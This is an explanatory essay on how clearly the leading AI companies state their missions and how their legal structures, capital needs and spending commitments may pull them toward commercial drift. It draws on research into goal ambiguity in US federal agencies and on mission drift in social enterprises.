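# Mission clarity and commercial drift in AI companies

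## The companies, their legal forms and their need for capital

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say that they exist to benefit humanity. They also sell products, compete for customers and raise money from investors who expect a return. A company's mission is the purpose it states in writing, whether on a website, in a public charter or in a document with legal force such as a certificate of incorporation. Mission clarity is the extent to which a reader can tell from the mission's wording which actions would serve it, which would breach it and what takes priority. Commercial drift is the movement of a company's conduct or stated purpose away from the mission and toward revenue or investor returns.

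OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm four years later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Since October 2025 that arm has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls (Fortune, 2025). Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. They had left OpenAI because they doubted it was on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and a separate trust elects a majority of its directors. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026.

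Google DeepMind started in London in 2010 as DeepMind. Google bought it in 2014, and it now belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. It has since merged with his rocket company, SpaceX (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026), which listed its shares in June 2026. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, and two partners started Safe Superintelligence, the youngest of the five companies, in June 2024 as a private for-profit company. Most of the evidence on missions concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which have built their missions into unusual legal structures and whose finances are at least partly public.

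### Four legal forms

A company's legal form settles who may take the profits and whom the people in charge must serve.

A nonprofit may earn a profit but may not distribute it to owners. Jens Dammann, a professor of corporate law at the University of Texas, calls this the non-distribution constraint in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*. Its directors owe their duties to the organization and its founding purpose, and its assets must remain dedicated to that purpose.

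An ordinary corporation's stockholders elect its directors and share in its profits. The directors owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders. American courts give boards wide discretion over day-to-day business, and a board can usually defend spending on safety research, for example, by pointing to the company's long-run value. Directors have less discretion when someone tries to buy the company. Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision, they must in certain conditions sell to the highest bidder, even one whose plans they distrust. Delaware's rules matter because OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware companies.

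A public benefit corporation (PBC) is still a for-profit company and can pay its stockholders. But its directors must balance investors' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The directors largely decide how much weight to give each. Dammann thinks that the Revlon doctrine does not bind such a board, but Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Engadget that nobody had yet tested the point in court.

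The purpose trust is the least familiar of the four. Its trustees hold property to advance an aim, and they owe their duties to that aim. Unlike an ordinary trust, it has no beneficiaries, the particular people for whom trustees hold property and who can take a trustee to court. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. It holds a special class of stock that carries the right to elect directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Tech Portal reports that the trust could elect four of the seven directors at the time of the listing.

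OpenAI and Anthropic have each combined two of these forms. A PBC raises money from investors, and a body with no stockholders has power over who sits on the PBC's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, owns shares in OpenAI Group and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the price rises far enough over 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI has presented the stake as a gain for the nonprofit, whose charitable resources will grow with the business. It is a gain, but it also gives the body overseeing the company a financial reason to want a higher share price.

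### Why an ordinary corporation seemed unsuitable

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compared the business structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that all three were based on the premise that AI's effects on society are too broad to leave to purely corporate incentives. Stockholders collect the returns from a successful AI system, while most of the people whom an accident or misuse would hurt own no stock. An ordinary board can look after those people as long as doing so is also profitable. The founders were thinking of cases where it isn't, such as when the company ought to hold back a profitable system. Anthropic wrote of wanting directors with the right incentives at "key junctures" where its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company.

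OpenAI was also concerned about how large the profits might be. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns at 100 times their money and assigned anything above that to the nonprofit. The cap suggests that OpenAI thought returns could exceed that level.

Staying a pure nonprofit would have met both concerns, but a nonprofit cannot offer investors a share of the profits, and advanced AI takes a great deal of money. OpenAI said in 2019 that no existing structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission. Engadget points out that Delaware's PBC law was nearly six years old by then. By the end of 2024 OpenAI was arguing for that form, saying that investors wanted conventional equity. Dorff was not convinced that capping returns at 100 times the investment had ever kept investors away. Still, OpenAI's case for changing its structure rested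 heavily on its need for capital. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes a letter in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put that need at hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions.

Google complicates the founders' argument because it states much the same premise but has kept the ordinary corporate form. The premise alone therefore does not determine a company's structure.

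### How much money is at stake

The figures for the two companies are not equally reliable. Anthropic's come from its prospectus, or S-1, which a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports on the amended version of November 2, in which the third-quarter results are unaudited (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

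OpenAI is a private company and publishes no such document. It discloses some figures itself, and others reach the press through investor presentations or unnamed sources. Forlini (2026) warned in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that such leaked figures often rest on non-standard measures. The main accounts of the third quarter are PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relays press coverage of an investor presentation, and a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times ran as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

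| | Anthropic (prospectus, via Nolan and The Tech Portal) | OpenAI | Basis of the OpenAI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | Investor presentation, via PYMNTS |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion | Unnamed source, via PYMNTS |
| Funds on hand, end of September | $131.8 billion | More than $130 billion | Company statement, via Hindustan Times |
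| Spending commitments, all or nearly all for computing | $895.4 billion | About $750 billion by the end of the decade | Wall Street Journal, without a named source, via Hindustan Times |

OpenAI was still ahead in 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.59 billion, according to its prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

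Anthropic declared a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of it was an accounting adjustment, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Some of Anthropic's funding came as convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss even though it has paid out no cash, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) explains.

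Reports on OpenAI's 2025 results have a similar gap. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, used leaked audited accounts to put the loss at about $38.5 billion, while TechSpot put it at $21 billion. Spending of $34 billion less revenue of $13 billion leaves $21 billion, so TechSpot's figure is probably the operating loss and Zitron's probably includes non-operating charges. Operating results are the better guide to commercial pressure. On that measure, Anthropic came close to breaking even in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned.

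Anthropic is under little financial strain, judging by what it has spent so far. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted about $141 billion raised before the listing and $131 billion still on hand. The listing then raised $81.3 billion, a small part of which went to founders who sold shares. Six technology companies, including some of Anthropic's suppliers, invested another $26 billion.

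Anthropic's financial strain comes from its commitments. Of the $895.4 billion total, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than the company would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate of sales. EconoTimes reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside that total. Long contracts make business sense because computing power bought at short notice costs significantly more, and Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on such purchases. But long contracts also commit the company to expenses it could otherwise cut. If Anthropic held back a model on safety grounds, it would lose the revenue and still have to pay for the computing power, unless it found someone else to take the capacity.

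OpenAI has commitments on a similar scale and is already losing cash. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples to $105 billion that year, according to unnamed sources cited by The Information and reported in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has said on the record that annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was close to $50 billion at the end of September. The Journal's unnamed sources said it had barely changed by the end of November and was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook.

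The size of OpenAI's computing bill is uncertain. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company gave investors a figure of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in a July presentation. Those figures may be spending plans, whereas the Journal's $750 billion counts signed contracts, but this is unclear from the reports.

New capital has also become harder for OpenAI to find. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion in committed capital at a valuation of $852 billion. In the autumn it sought at least $30 billion more, then cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, and by November 6 it had received about $11 billion, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in Nairametrics. Its valuation had still risen to $1.25 trillion.

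Amazon promised $50 billion in the March round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). SoftBank had earlier made a $22.5 billion investment conditional on the 2025 restructuring, SiliconANGLE reported. Terms like these give the directors a financial reason to favor particular decisions, including decisions about the company's legal form, before they have weighed them against the mission.

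On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". He said the new money only strengthened that resolve. Lévesque, whose study came out the same day, concluded that the leading AI companies all end up resolving such tensions in favor of financial interest, whatever their structure. These opposing views raise the questions of whether a written purpose can withstand pressure of this size and whether its wording makes any difference.

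## What makes a mission clear, and how clarity is measured

A mission can restrain a company only if some actions would plainly breach it. In a doctoral study of US federal programs, Jung (2009) argued that there is more to clarity than numerical precision, using the goals of putting men on the moon and promoting public welfare as examples. Neither goal contains a number, but everyone can tell whether astronauts have landed on the moon, while people can argue indefinitely about whether a policy has promoted public welfare.

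Much of the research on vague goals concerns government agencies, which have no profit figure to show how well they are doing. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, defined goal ambiguity as the "leeway for interpretation" that an organization's goals allow. They divided it into four kinds, based on whether readers understand the mission, whether it directs action, whether anyone can judge success, and whether the goals are ranked by priority.

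### Four kinds of ambiguity

Mission comprehension ambiguity is doubt about what a mission means or how to explain it to someone else. Chun and Rainey measured it by scoring each agency's mission statement on the Gunning Fog index, a formula that estimates how hard a text is to read.

Directive goal ambiguity is the leeway that staff have when they turn a mission into instructions for specific actions. A federal agency acts under statutes, and where a statute is vague the agency has to write rules to fill the gaps. Chun and Rainey therefore divided the number of pages of rules that each agency had issued by the number of pages of statute that it administered. An agency with 500 pages of rules and 50 pages of statute would score 10. The ratio is a rough proxy, since a technical subject may need long rules even under a precise statute. Lee (2006), in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*,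 notes that it had a correlation of only 0.29 with another measure of the same thing. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.)

Evaluative goal ambiguity is room for disagreement about whether an organization is making progress. US law requires federal agencies to publish performance indicators, and Chun and Rainey calculated what share of each agency's indicators were subjective or merely counted work done. The annual number of aviation accidents is an objective measure of results. The number of inspections is also objective, but it counts work done, and an agency could double it without making anyone safer. "Successful identification of terrorist threats" is subjective because there is no agreed test for it. This measure of ambiguity has stronger support than the page ratio. The Government Accountability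 Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had separately graded the clarity of 24 agencies' plans, and Lee reports a correlation of 0.52 between poor grades and high ambiguity scores.

Priority goal ambiguity is leeway in deciding which of several goals comes first. Chun and Rainey measured it by counting each agency's long-term goals and annual targets, putting both counts on a common scale and averaging them. Goals are easy to count consistently, but the count doesn't show whether they are ranked. An agency with ten goals in strict order leaves less room for argument about priorities than an agency with two unranked goals.

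These distinctions matter because the four kinds of ambiguity have different consequences. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, compared their measures with employees' ratings of each agency's managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality. According to Jung's summary, directive and evaluative ambiguity were associated with worse ratings on all four aspects of performance, and priority ambiguity with worse ratings only for managerial effectiveness. The ratings are opinions, and the causation could run the other way, because an agency that is doing badly has a reason to choose indicators that hide it.

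### The missions of five AI companies

The four definitions apply to companies more easily than the measures do. An AI company has no statute with pages to count, and it does not have to publish performance indicators for its mission. Grading the missions therefore takes judgment. One reader assigned the grades below, and no second reader checked them.

OpenAI's mission statement comes from its 2018 charter, and the company repeated it when it restructured in 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind state their missions on their websites. xAI's mission statement predates its merger with SpaceX, and Safe Superintelligence's comes from its June 2024 launch statement.

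| Company | Mission | Can readers understand it? | Does it direct action? | Can anyone judge success? | Are its goals ranked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Partly | No | No | No |
| Anthropic | "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI" | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Google DeepMind | "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
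| xAI | "understand the universe" | Yes | No | No | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Three of the missions depend on a technical term. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition makes the term clearer, although people could still dispute when AI had reached "most". Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in almost every field. The missions of Google DeepMind and xAI use ordinary words, but readers who understand a word like "benefit" may still disagree about what counts as one.

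Safe Superintelligence's mission has the clearest wording for directing action. A chatbot for tax advice, for example, would fall outside it. Google DeepMind's mission is at least specific about building AI, but it doesn't define the standard of care that "responsibly" implies. OpenAI's mission is compatible with building AGI, helping someone else build it safely, and lobbying governments to slow it down. Much the same is true of Anthropic's. xAI's mission is broad enough to cover building a telescope as well as a language model.

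Success is hard to judge for each of these missions. Safe Superintelligence's goal resembles the moon landing in that a superintelligent system will either exist or not, but the company has given no test for "safe". A catastrophe caused by AI would clearly mean that Anthropic's mission had failed, but nobody could declare success until the transition to transformative AI was over, and people would disagree about when that was. OpenAI wants AGI to benefit "all of humanity", but nobody can add up the benefits and harms to everyone. xAI's goal is to understand the universe, which will never be fully understood.

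The missions also differ in how far they rank one aim above another. All five would do well by Chun and Rainey's count, since each states only one or two goals, but conflicts arise within those goals. OpenAI could spread benefits faster by releasing models sooner, or protect people better by releasing them later, and its mission does not rank the two. The words "safely" and "responsibly" in the missions of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggest that they accept some limit on speed. Safe Superintelligence went further in its launch statement, which describes a plan to advance capabilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

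None of the five missions mentions revenue or investors. This omission doesn't establish that the mission comes before profit, though readers may take it that way. Directors of a public benefit corporation also can't tell from the wording how much weight to give investors' returns.

A hard case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a company has trained a model that it expects to earn billions of dollars. Its evaluators cannot tell whether the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Further tests would take six months, and competitors are likely to release similar models by then. Could an employee work out from the mission whether to release the model?

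At OpenAI, one executive could cite the ten-word mission to defend the release because millions of people would gain from the model, and another could cite it to oppose the release because a disaster might harm everyone. OpenAI has never read "ensure" so strictly that it must wait until it knows the risk and can guarantee a benefit, a standard that would rule out nearly every release. The charter also commits the company to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity, but it sets no level of risk at which to hold a model back.

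The word "safely" in Anthropic's mission suggests caution, but it describes the world's transition, not the particular release. Executives who believe the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers can argue that the release serves the mission. The company has long given a similar reason for building advanced models at all. At Google DeepMind, the argument would be about whether releasing the model was responsible, which restates the original question. xAI's mission is irrelevant to the case unless someone argues that the revenue would pay for science.

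Only Safe Superintelligence's statement gives an answer, which is to hold the model back. If the evaluators cannot tell how dangerous the model is, nobody has shown that safety is ahead of capabilities, and an interim product would serve none of the company's goals. The statement still leaves open who decides whether a system is safe, and the company wrote it at its launch, when it had no product to hold back.

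Any of the companies could settle the case in its mission by stating a threshold and who decides whether it has been met. For example, the mission might bar the company from releasing a model until an outside evaluator finds that the model does not pose a listed danger. Companies usually put such detail in separate safety policies, which executives can revise more easily than a legal charter.

### Readability scores

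Grading by judgment is slow and open to bias, so some researchers prefer a formula. The best known is the Gunning Fog index, which the American businessman Robert Gunning devised in 1952, according to AIA's *In praise of plain English* (2025), a guide from the American Institute of Architects. The result stands for years of schooling: a score of 17 presumes a reader with 17 years of it, as AIA's *Measuring writing quality* (2025) explains. The formula is:

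Fog index = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

OpenAI's mission, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", has ten words. Five of them, or 50%, have at least three syllables (*artificial*, *general*, *intelligence*, *benefits* and *humanity*), so the score is 0.4 × (10 + 50) = 24. A reader would supposedly need 24 years of schooling, which is more than most people with doctorates have. For comparison, *Are Disclosures Readable?* (Benoliel and Zheng, 2018) scored 523 legal disclosures that American franchise companies give to prospective franchisees, and judged them normally unreadable because they required, on average, more than 20 years of education.

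Most people would rather read OpenAI's ten words than a franchise disclosure. The formula suits longer passages, where a few long words make little difference, and its scores are erratic for a single short sentence. By the same method, Safe Superintelligence's mission scores 8.2, Anthropic's 11.5, Google DeepMind's 22.4 and xAI's 27.9. xAI's "Understand the universe" is rated the hardest of the five because two of its three words have three syllables. Adding "to" at the start lowers the score to 21.6.

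Scoring longer texts would fix the erratic results, but the Fog index would still ignore meaning, which is a deeper problem. "To make AI go well for us all" scores 3.2, where lower is better, though it is at least as vague as OpenAI's mission and nobody could judge whether a company had achieved it. "To publish an independent evaluation of every model before deployment" scores 16, five times worse, though any outsider could check whether a company had done it.

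Long words sometimes accompany lost clarity. *Cognitively Loaded?* repeats the writer Dan Heath's example of a pizza parlor whose mission is "to serve the tastiest damn pizza in Wake County". A committee revises this to "to present with integrity the highest-quality entertainment solutions to families". The full original sentence scores about 8 on the index, and the full revision scores about 20. The index tracks clarity in this case because the committee replaced a concrete claim with abstractions, and English abstractions tend to be long.

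Evidence from federal agencies gives less support to the index. Jung reports that, of Chun and Rainey's four measures, only the Fog score had no significant relationship to any of the factors they expected to explain ambiguity, such as an agency's age or source of funds. Agencies whose missions were harder to read also had better ratings for managerial effectiveness and customer service. The score probably measures something other than the kind of clarity that helps people do their jobs, since obscure wording is unlikely to have improved the service.

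Researchers have nevertheless continued to use it. *Mission Statements in Universities* (2021) compared universities' Fog scores with their places in two rankings. In *Seeing the Vision*, Banerjee, Dhole and Mishra (2025) used readability to measure the clarity of listed Indian firms' vision and mission statements between 2011 and 2022. Firms with more readable statements had higher market values, which they attribute to more efficient operations and more productive staff. Another possibility is that well-run firms hire people who write well. In either case, the result is about how easy a statement is to read, and a firm could have a readable mission that ruled nothing out.

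### Expert coding

Expert coding keeps human judgment but makes it checkable. Researchers write down their criteria, with examples of each grade, and several people apply them independently to the same texts. If the grades largely match, they depend on the criteria rather than on who applied them. Otherwise, the researchers need to rewrite the criteria or admit that the question has no stable answer.

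Chun and Rainey followed this procedure for evaluative ambiguity. Three coders decided whether each performance indicator was subjective or objective, and whether it concerned workload or results. For example, "Number of parks in good or improved condition" counted as subjective, despite being a number, because it relied on officials' assessments of their own work. To test the procedure, another coder graded the indicators of 20 randomly chosen agencies, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.91 with the originals. Lee repeated the check with a further coder and obtained 0.97.

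Those figures are high, but a correlation is a generous test of agreement. If one coder rated every agency exactly 20 points vaguer than another did, the correlation would be perfect and the two would never have agreed. Cohen's kappa is stricter. It compares how often two coders chose the same grade with how often they would have done so by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

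Grading five missions on four kinds of ambiguity takes 20 decisions. Suppose two coders agreed on 16 of them, or 80%, and would have agreed on 40% by chance. Kappa would then be (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.67, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Such a study of the AI companies would be cheap, but the existing research on mission wording has not graded their missions. Chun, Rainey and Lee studied federal agencies, and even the more recent work by Banerjee and colleagues, from March 2025, scored Indian firms in general. Coders would have to decide which text to grade, since a company may state its purpose differently on its website and in its certificate of incorporation. They should also grade the texts with the companies' names removed, because a coder who distrusts Elon Musk or admires Ilya Sutskever may let that opinion affect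 the score.

### Employee surveys

A mission that looks vague to outsiders may be clear to employees because colleagues and managers have explained it to them. Researchers try to capture this with surveys. They typically ask employees how far they agree with statements about the organization's goals, score each answer from one to five, and average the scores. Jung (2014), in *Organizational goal ambiguity and job satisfaction in the public sector*, measured mission comprehension this way, using a 2005 survey of federal employees instead of the Fog index. Employees who found the mission less clear were less satisfied with their jobs.

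Surveys also have a weakness, because people tend to think their own goals are clear. Almost all scholars hold that government agencies have vaguer goals than businesses do. But Jung notes that when researchers have asked managers, those in government have rated their goals as clear as private-sector managers have rated theirs. Either the scholars are wrong or the managers have grown used to the vagueness. Partly because of this conflict, Chun and Rainey looked for measures that didn't depend on anyone's impressions.

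The problem could be serious at an AI company, where every employee might report a clear understanding of "benefits all of humanity" but interpret it differently from their colleagues. A better survey would give employees the same hard case, such as the model with an unknown weapons risk, and record whether they drew the same conclusion from the mission. Agreement would be better evidence of clarity than employees' confidence in their own understanding.

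### Clear missions and company performance

*Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019) relied on what employees believed, because previous research had found that the values companies advertise on their websites predict little about results. It used 456,666 responses, collected between 2006 and 2011, from employees of 429 listed American companies that had applied for a place on *Fortune* magazine's list of the best employers. The employees had rated 57 statements about their workplace.

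They first averaged responses to four statements about purpose, including "My work has special meaning", and compared the result with two measures of performance, return on assets and Tobin's Q. Return on assets is operating profit divided by the value of what the company owns. Tobin's Q compares the market's valuation of those assets with their value in the company's accounts. Purpose on its own had no clear positive relationship with either measure.

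Employees tended to answer certain groups of statements alike, and these groups revealed two kinds of purpose. In some companies, purpose went with camaraderie, and in others with clarity from management, which covered statements such as "Management makes its expectations clear". Purpose with camaraderie had no relationship with performance. But moving from the bottom tenth of companies to the top tenth on purpose with clarity was associated with a rise of 3.8% in return on assets, in a sample where the average return was 10%. An investor holding shares in companies with high purpose and clarity would have earned up to 7.6% a year more than the shares' risk explained.

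The link with return on assets disappeared once the authors controlled for the previous year's return, which suggests that profitable companies may seem clearer to their employees. The link with Tobin's Q remained after the same control. The authors found that middle managers and salaried professionals accounted for the whole relationship, and that senior executives' beliefs made no difference. If success were creating the sense of purpose, executives and sales staff should have shown it most, since their pay depends most on results. This is a reasonable argument against reverse causation, but the authors do not claim causation. The sample was also limited to large companies that had chosen to compete for a place on the list.

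For an AI company's mission, the bigger limitation is that employees rated the clarity of management's expectations rather than the mission itself. A company whose managers set precise sales targets could score very well on "Management makes its expectations clear". The study shows that purpose and good direction from management together correlate with profit, but not that the purpose was clear or that the direction served it.

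For *Does Mission Matter?* (1995), Bart and Baetz sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 500 large Canadian industrial companies and received 136 usable replies (27.2%). They compared companies with and without a mission statement on eight measures, including sales, profits, growth and the statement's influence on employees' behavior, and found no significant difference on any.

How companies used the mission seemed to matter more. Bart and Baetz asked how much each company considered its mission in ten kinds of decision, including budgets, recruitment, performance reviews and rewards. Companies that did so to a high degree performed better on six of the eight measures. This is the strongest result in the study, and it fits the findings on federal agencies, where directive ambiguity was associated with worse performance. A mission seems to help when people can use it to make decisions,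 although a profitable company may also have more time for such exercises.

The results on wording run against the usual advice, but the evidence is thin. Statements of up to 43 words did better than longer ones on some measures, and so did statements that named few objectives and didn't define the company's business or customers. The study compared seven features of the wording with eight measures of performance, for a total of 56 tests, and generally accepted a result if it had less than a 10% chance of arising by accident. Luck alone would produce about six such results, and the study reported nine. It is also a preliminary working paper, and the executives who judged the mission's influence on employees also judged its quality.

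Jung's own study has a much larger sample (767 federal programs) and more consistent results. Programs with vaguer goals scored lower on the government's official ratings. But according to Lee, the assessors' questions included whether a program had a limited number of specific long-term goals, so a program would lose points for having vague goals.

All of these studies test whether clarity improves performance, which for companies mostly means sales, profits and market value. None records a case in which a company's mission conflicted with its profits, so they cannot show whether a clear mission helps a company turn down money. A company could do well on all eight of Bart and Baetz's measures while abandoning its mission.

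### The case for a vague mission

Some scholars doubt that an organization should want a clear mission. In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that organizations often have good reasons to be vague. People who disagree about particulars can unite behind an abstract goal because each can interpret it in their own way. Vague wording also lets an organization adapt to new circumstances without renouncing what it said before. And it lets people later deny an unwelcome interpretation, which protects both working relationships and those already in charge.

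Research on government supports part of this. *A conceptual framework for analysis of goal ambiguity in public organizations*, by Rainey and Jung, reviews both good and bad effects of ambiguity. Jung explains that legislators often need vague language to assemble a majority, because a precise bill would lose the votes of everyone who disliked one of its details. He cites a comparison of American and British policies on personal information, which found that more explicit goals led to more conflict and left less room for change.

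An AI company has similar reasons to keep its mission general. It needs safety researchers, product managers and investors to work together, and they might not agree on a detailed statement of what AI is for. The technology also changes quickly, so a company that had written numerical limits into its mission in 2018 would probably have chosen the wrong numbers.

But this flexibility benefits whoever has the authority to interpret the mission. Jung cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson's observation that vague goals help bureaucracies keep their power. In a company, the executives and directors who do most of the interpreting also answer to investors. Researchers and users who interpret the mission differently can object, but its vague wording gives them little evidence that their reading is right.

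Lee's results suggest that goals aren't always vague by design. Across 115 federal agencies, those that received more attention from Congress, the president and the media had goals that were harder to evaluate and less clearly ranked. This is what one would expect if outside pressure made goals vaguer, whether or not anyone intended it. Attention from Congress had less effect on the clarity of an agency's priorities when a board ran the agency, or when its leaders served fixed terms or had to have specific qualifications. None of these protections weakened the effect of attention from the president. The parallel with AI companies is loose, because members of Congress are not investors, but it gives some reason to ask who chooses a company's directors as well as how its mission is worded.

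Some parts of a mission also need more flexibility than others. A company can leave its ultimate aim broad and still be exact about a few things it will not do. Safe Superintelligence did roughly this when it ruled out interim products without specifying how it would make a superintelligence safe.

A broad aim has a further disadvantage in a company that also has a revenue target. Chun and Rainey found less directive, evaluative and priority ambiguity in agencies that earned more of their money from customers. Lee connects this with the common view that sales and profits give an organization a clear measure of success. Jung reviews goal-setting experiments, which have repeatedly found that people achieve more with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best. An AI company's revenue target is specific, has a deadline and appears in every quarterly report. A mission to benefit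 humanity has none of these features, so even employees who sincerely believe in it may find that the target shapes more of their working day.

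## What counts as commercial drift, and what causes it

Commercial drift is movement away from a company's mission that favors revenue or investors' returns. A revenue target that shapes daily work is not drift in itself, since a company can earn a great deal while fully carrying out its mission. Neglecting the mission through incompetence, or to please a government, is not commercial drift either.

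Most research on the subject concerns social enterprises, which pursue a social aim by selling goods or services. Microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people, are the usual example. In 2011 the Nobel Peace Prize winner Muhammad Yunus accused several lenders of pursuing profit at the expense of the poor, as Grimes, Williams and Zhao recount in *Anchors Aweigh*. Other critics pointed to growing loan sizes, a sign that wealthier borrowers were replacing the people the lenders had set out to help.

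### Drift, adaptation, open change and decoupling

Suppose a lender's mission is to lend to the poorest households in its region. It replaces its traveling agents with a phone app, which costs less and reaches more of the same households. The lender has adapted its means to the same end. But if it turns out that the poorest households own no phones, and the lender keeps the app because it is profitable, the adaptation has become drift. Checking once at the start is therefore not enough. *Safeguarding purpose integrity in social enterprises*, a case study of the banking group ProCredit over time, describes a continuing judgment about whether an organization's means still fit its ends as conditions change.

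Now suppose that the lender announces it will serve small businesses too, and rewrites its mission to match. It has misled nobody. Staff and donors can object or leave, and from then on they can judge the lender by the new text. Openness doesn't settle whether the rewrite is commercial drift, though. Measured against the old mission, a new one that makes room for more profitable borrowers is a move toward revenue. One that added free financial advice for poor households would not be. (OpenAI's restructuring of 2025 was also public, but it changed the company's legal form and kept the ten-word mission.)

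Decoupling is a lasting gap between what an organization states and what it does. The lender still says it serves the poorest households, but its loans go to shopkeepers. Grimes and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a tactic in which an organization sets up visible structures that show concern for some group while shielding its main business from that concern. Their example is oil companies that market their alternative energy investments far more heavily than the size of those investments justifies. An AI company could do the same by appointing a safety committee that never sees a model before its release.

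Drift and decoupling can occur separately, because drift is a change over time and decoupling is a state. A lender that claimed a mission of serving the poor but never lent to them was decoupled from the start and has not drifted. But drift often ends in decoupling, because changing who gets the loans is easier than publicly renouncing the mission.

Scholars disagree about whether drift depends on what outsiders think. Grimes and colleagues hold that it does, defining mission drift as a discontinuity that audiences perceive between an organization's actions and its image. This definition helps explain scandals and apologies, which their theory is largely about. It is less useful for judging a company, because a company that hid its conduct well would not count as having drifted, while one that critics falsely accused would. Commercial drift depends on what the company did, and outsiders'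 perceptions are only evidence of it.

They also disagree about intention. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, a reply to the earlier article, object that it conflates drift with strategic change. Previous work had treated drift as a slow, unintended process that people often recognize only in retrospect. *From mission drift to practice drift* is stricter still and defines practice drift as a process that the people involved do not intend, notice or want. That definition would exclude most of what critics hold against AI companies, whose boards and executives made the disputed decisions deliberately. Excluding those decisions makes little sense, because their cumulative direction can be commercial even if each one was well justified and none was meant to abandon the mission.

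Varendh-Mansson and colleagues raise a more difficult objection, which is that the theory assumes a single, clear mission that everyone accepts. Many organizations pursue several goals at once, and when they blend them, observers have no fixed point from which to measure drift. A nanotechnology startup that does more basic research might be neglecting its products or investing in better ones. A company whose mission is to benefit all of humanity presents the same problem. If almost anything is compatible with the mission, nobody can show that the company has moved away from it, and people who favor a change will see it as adaptation.

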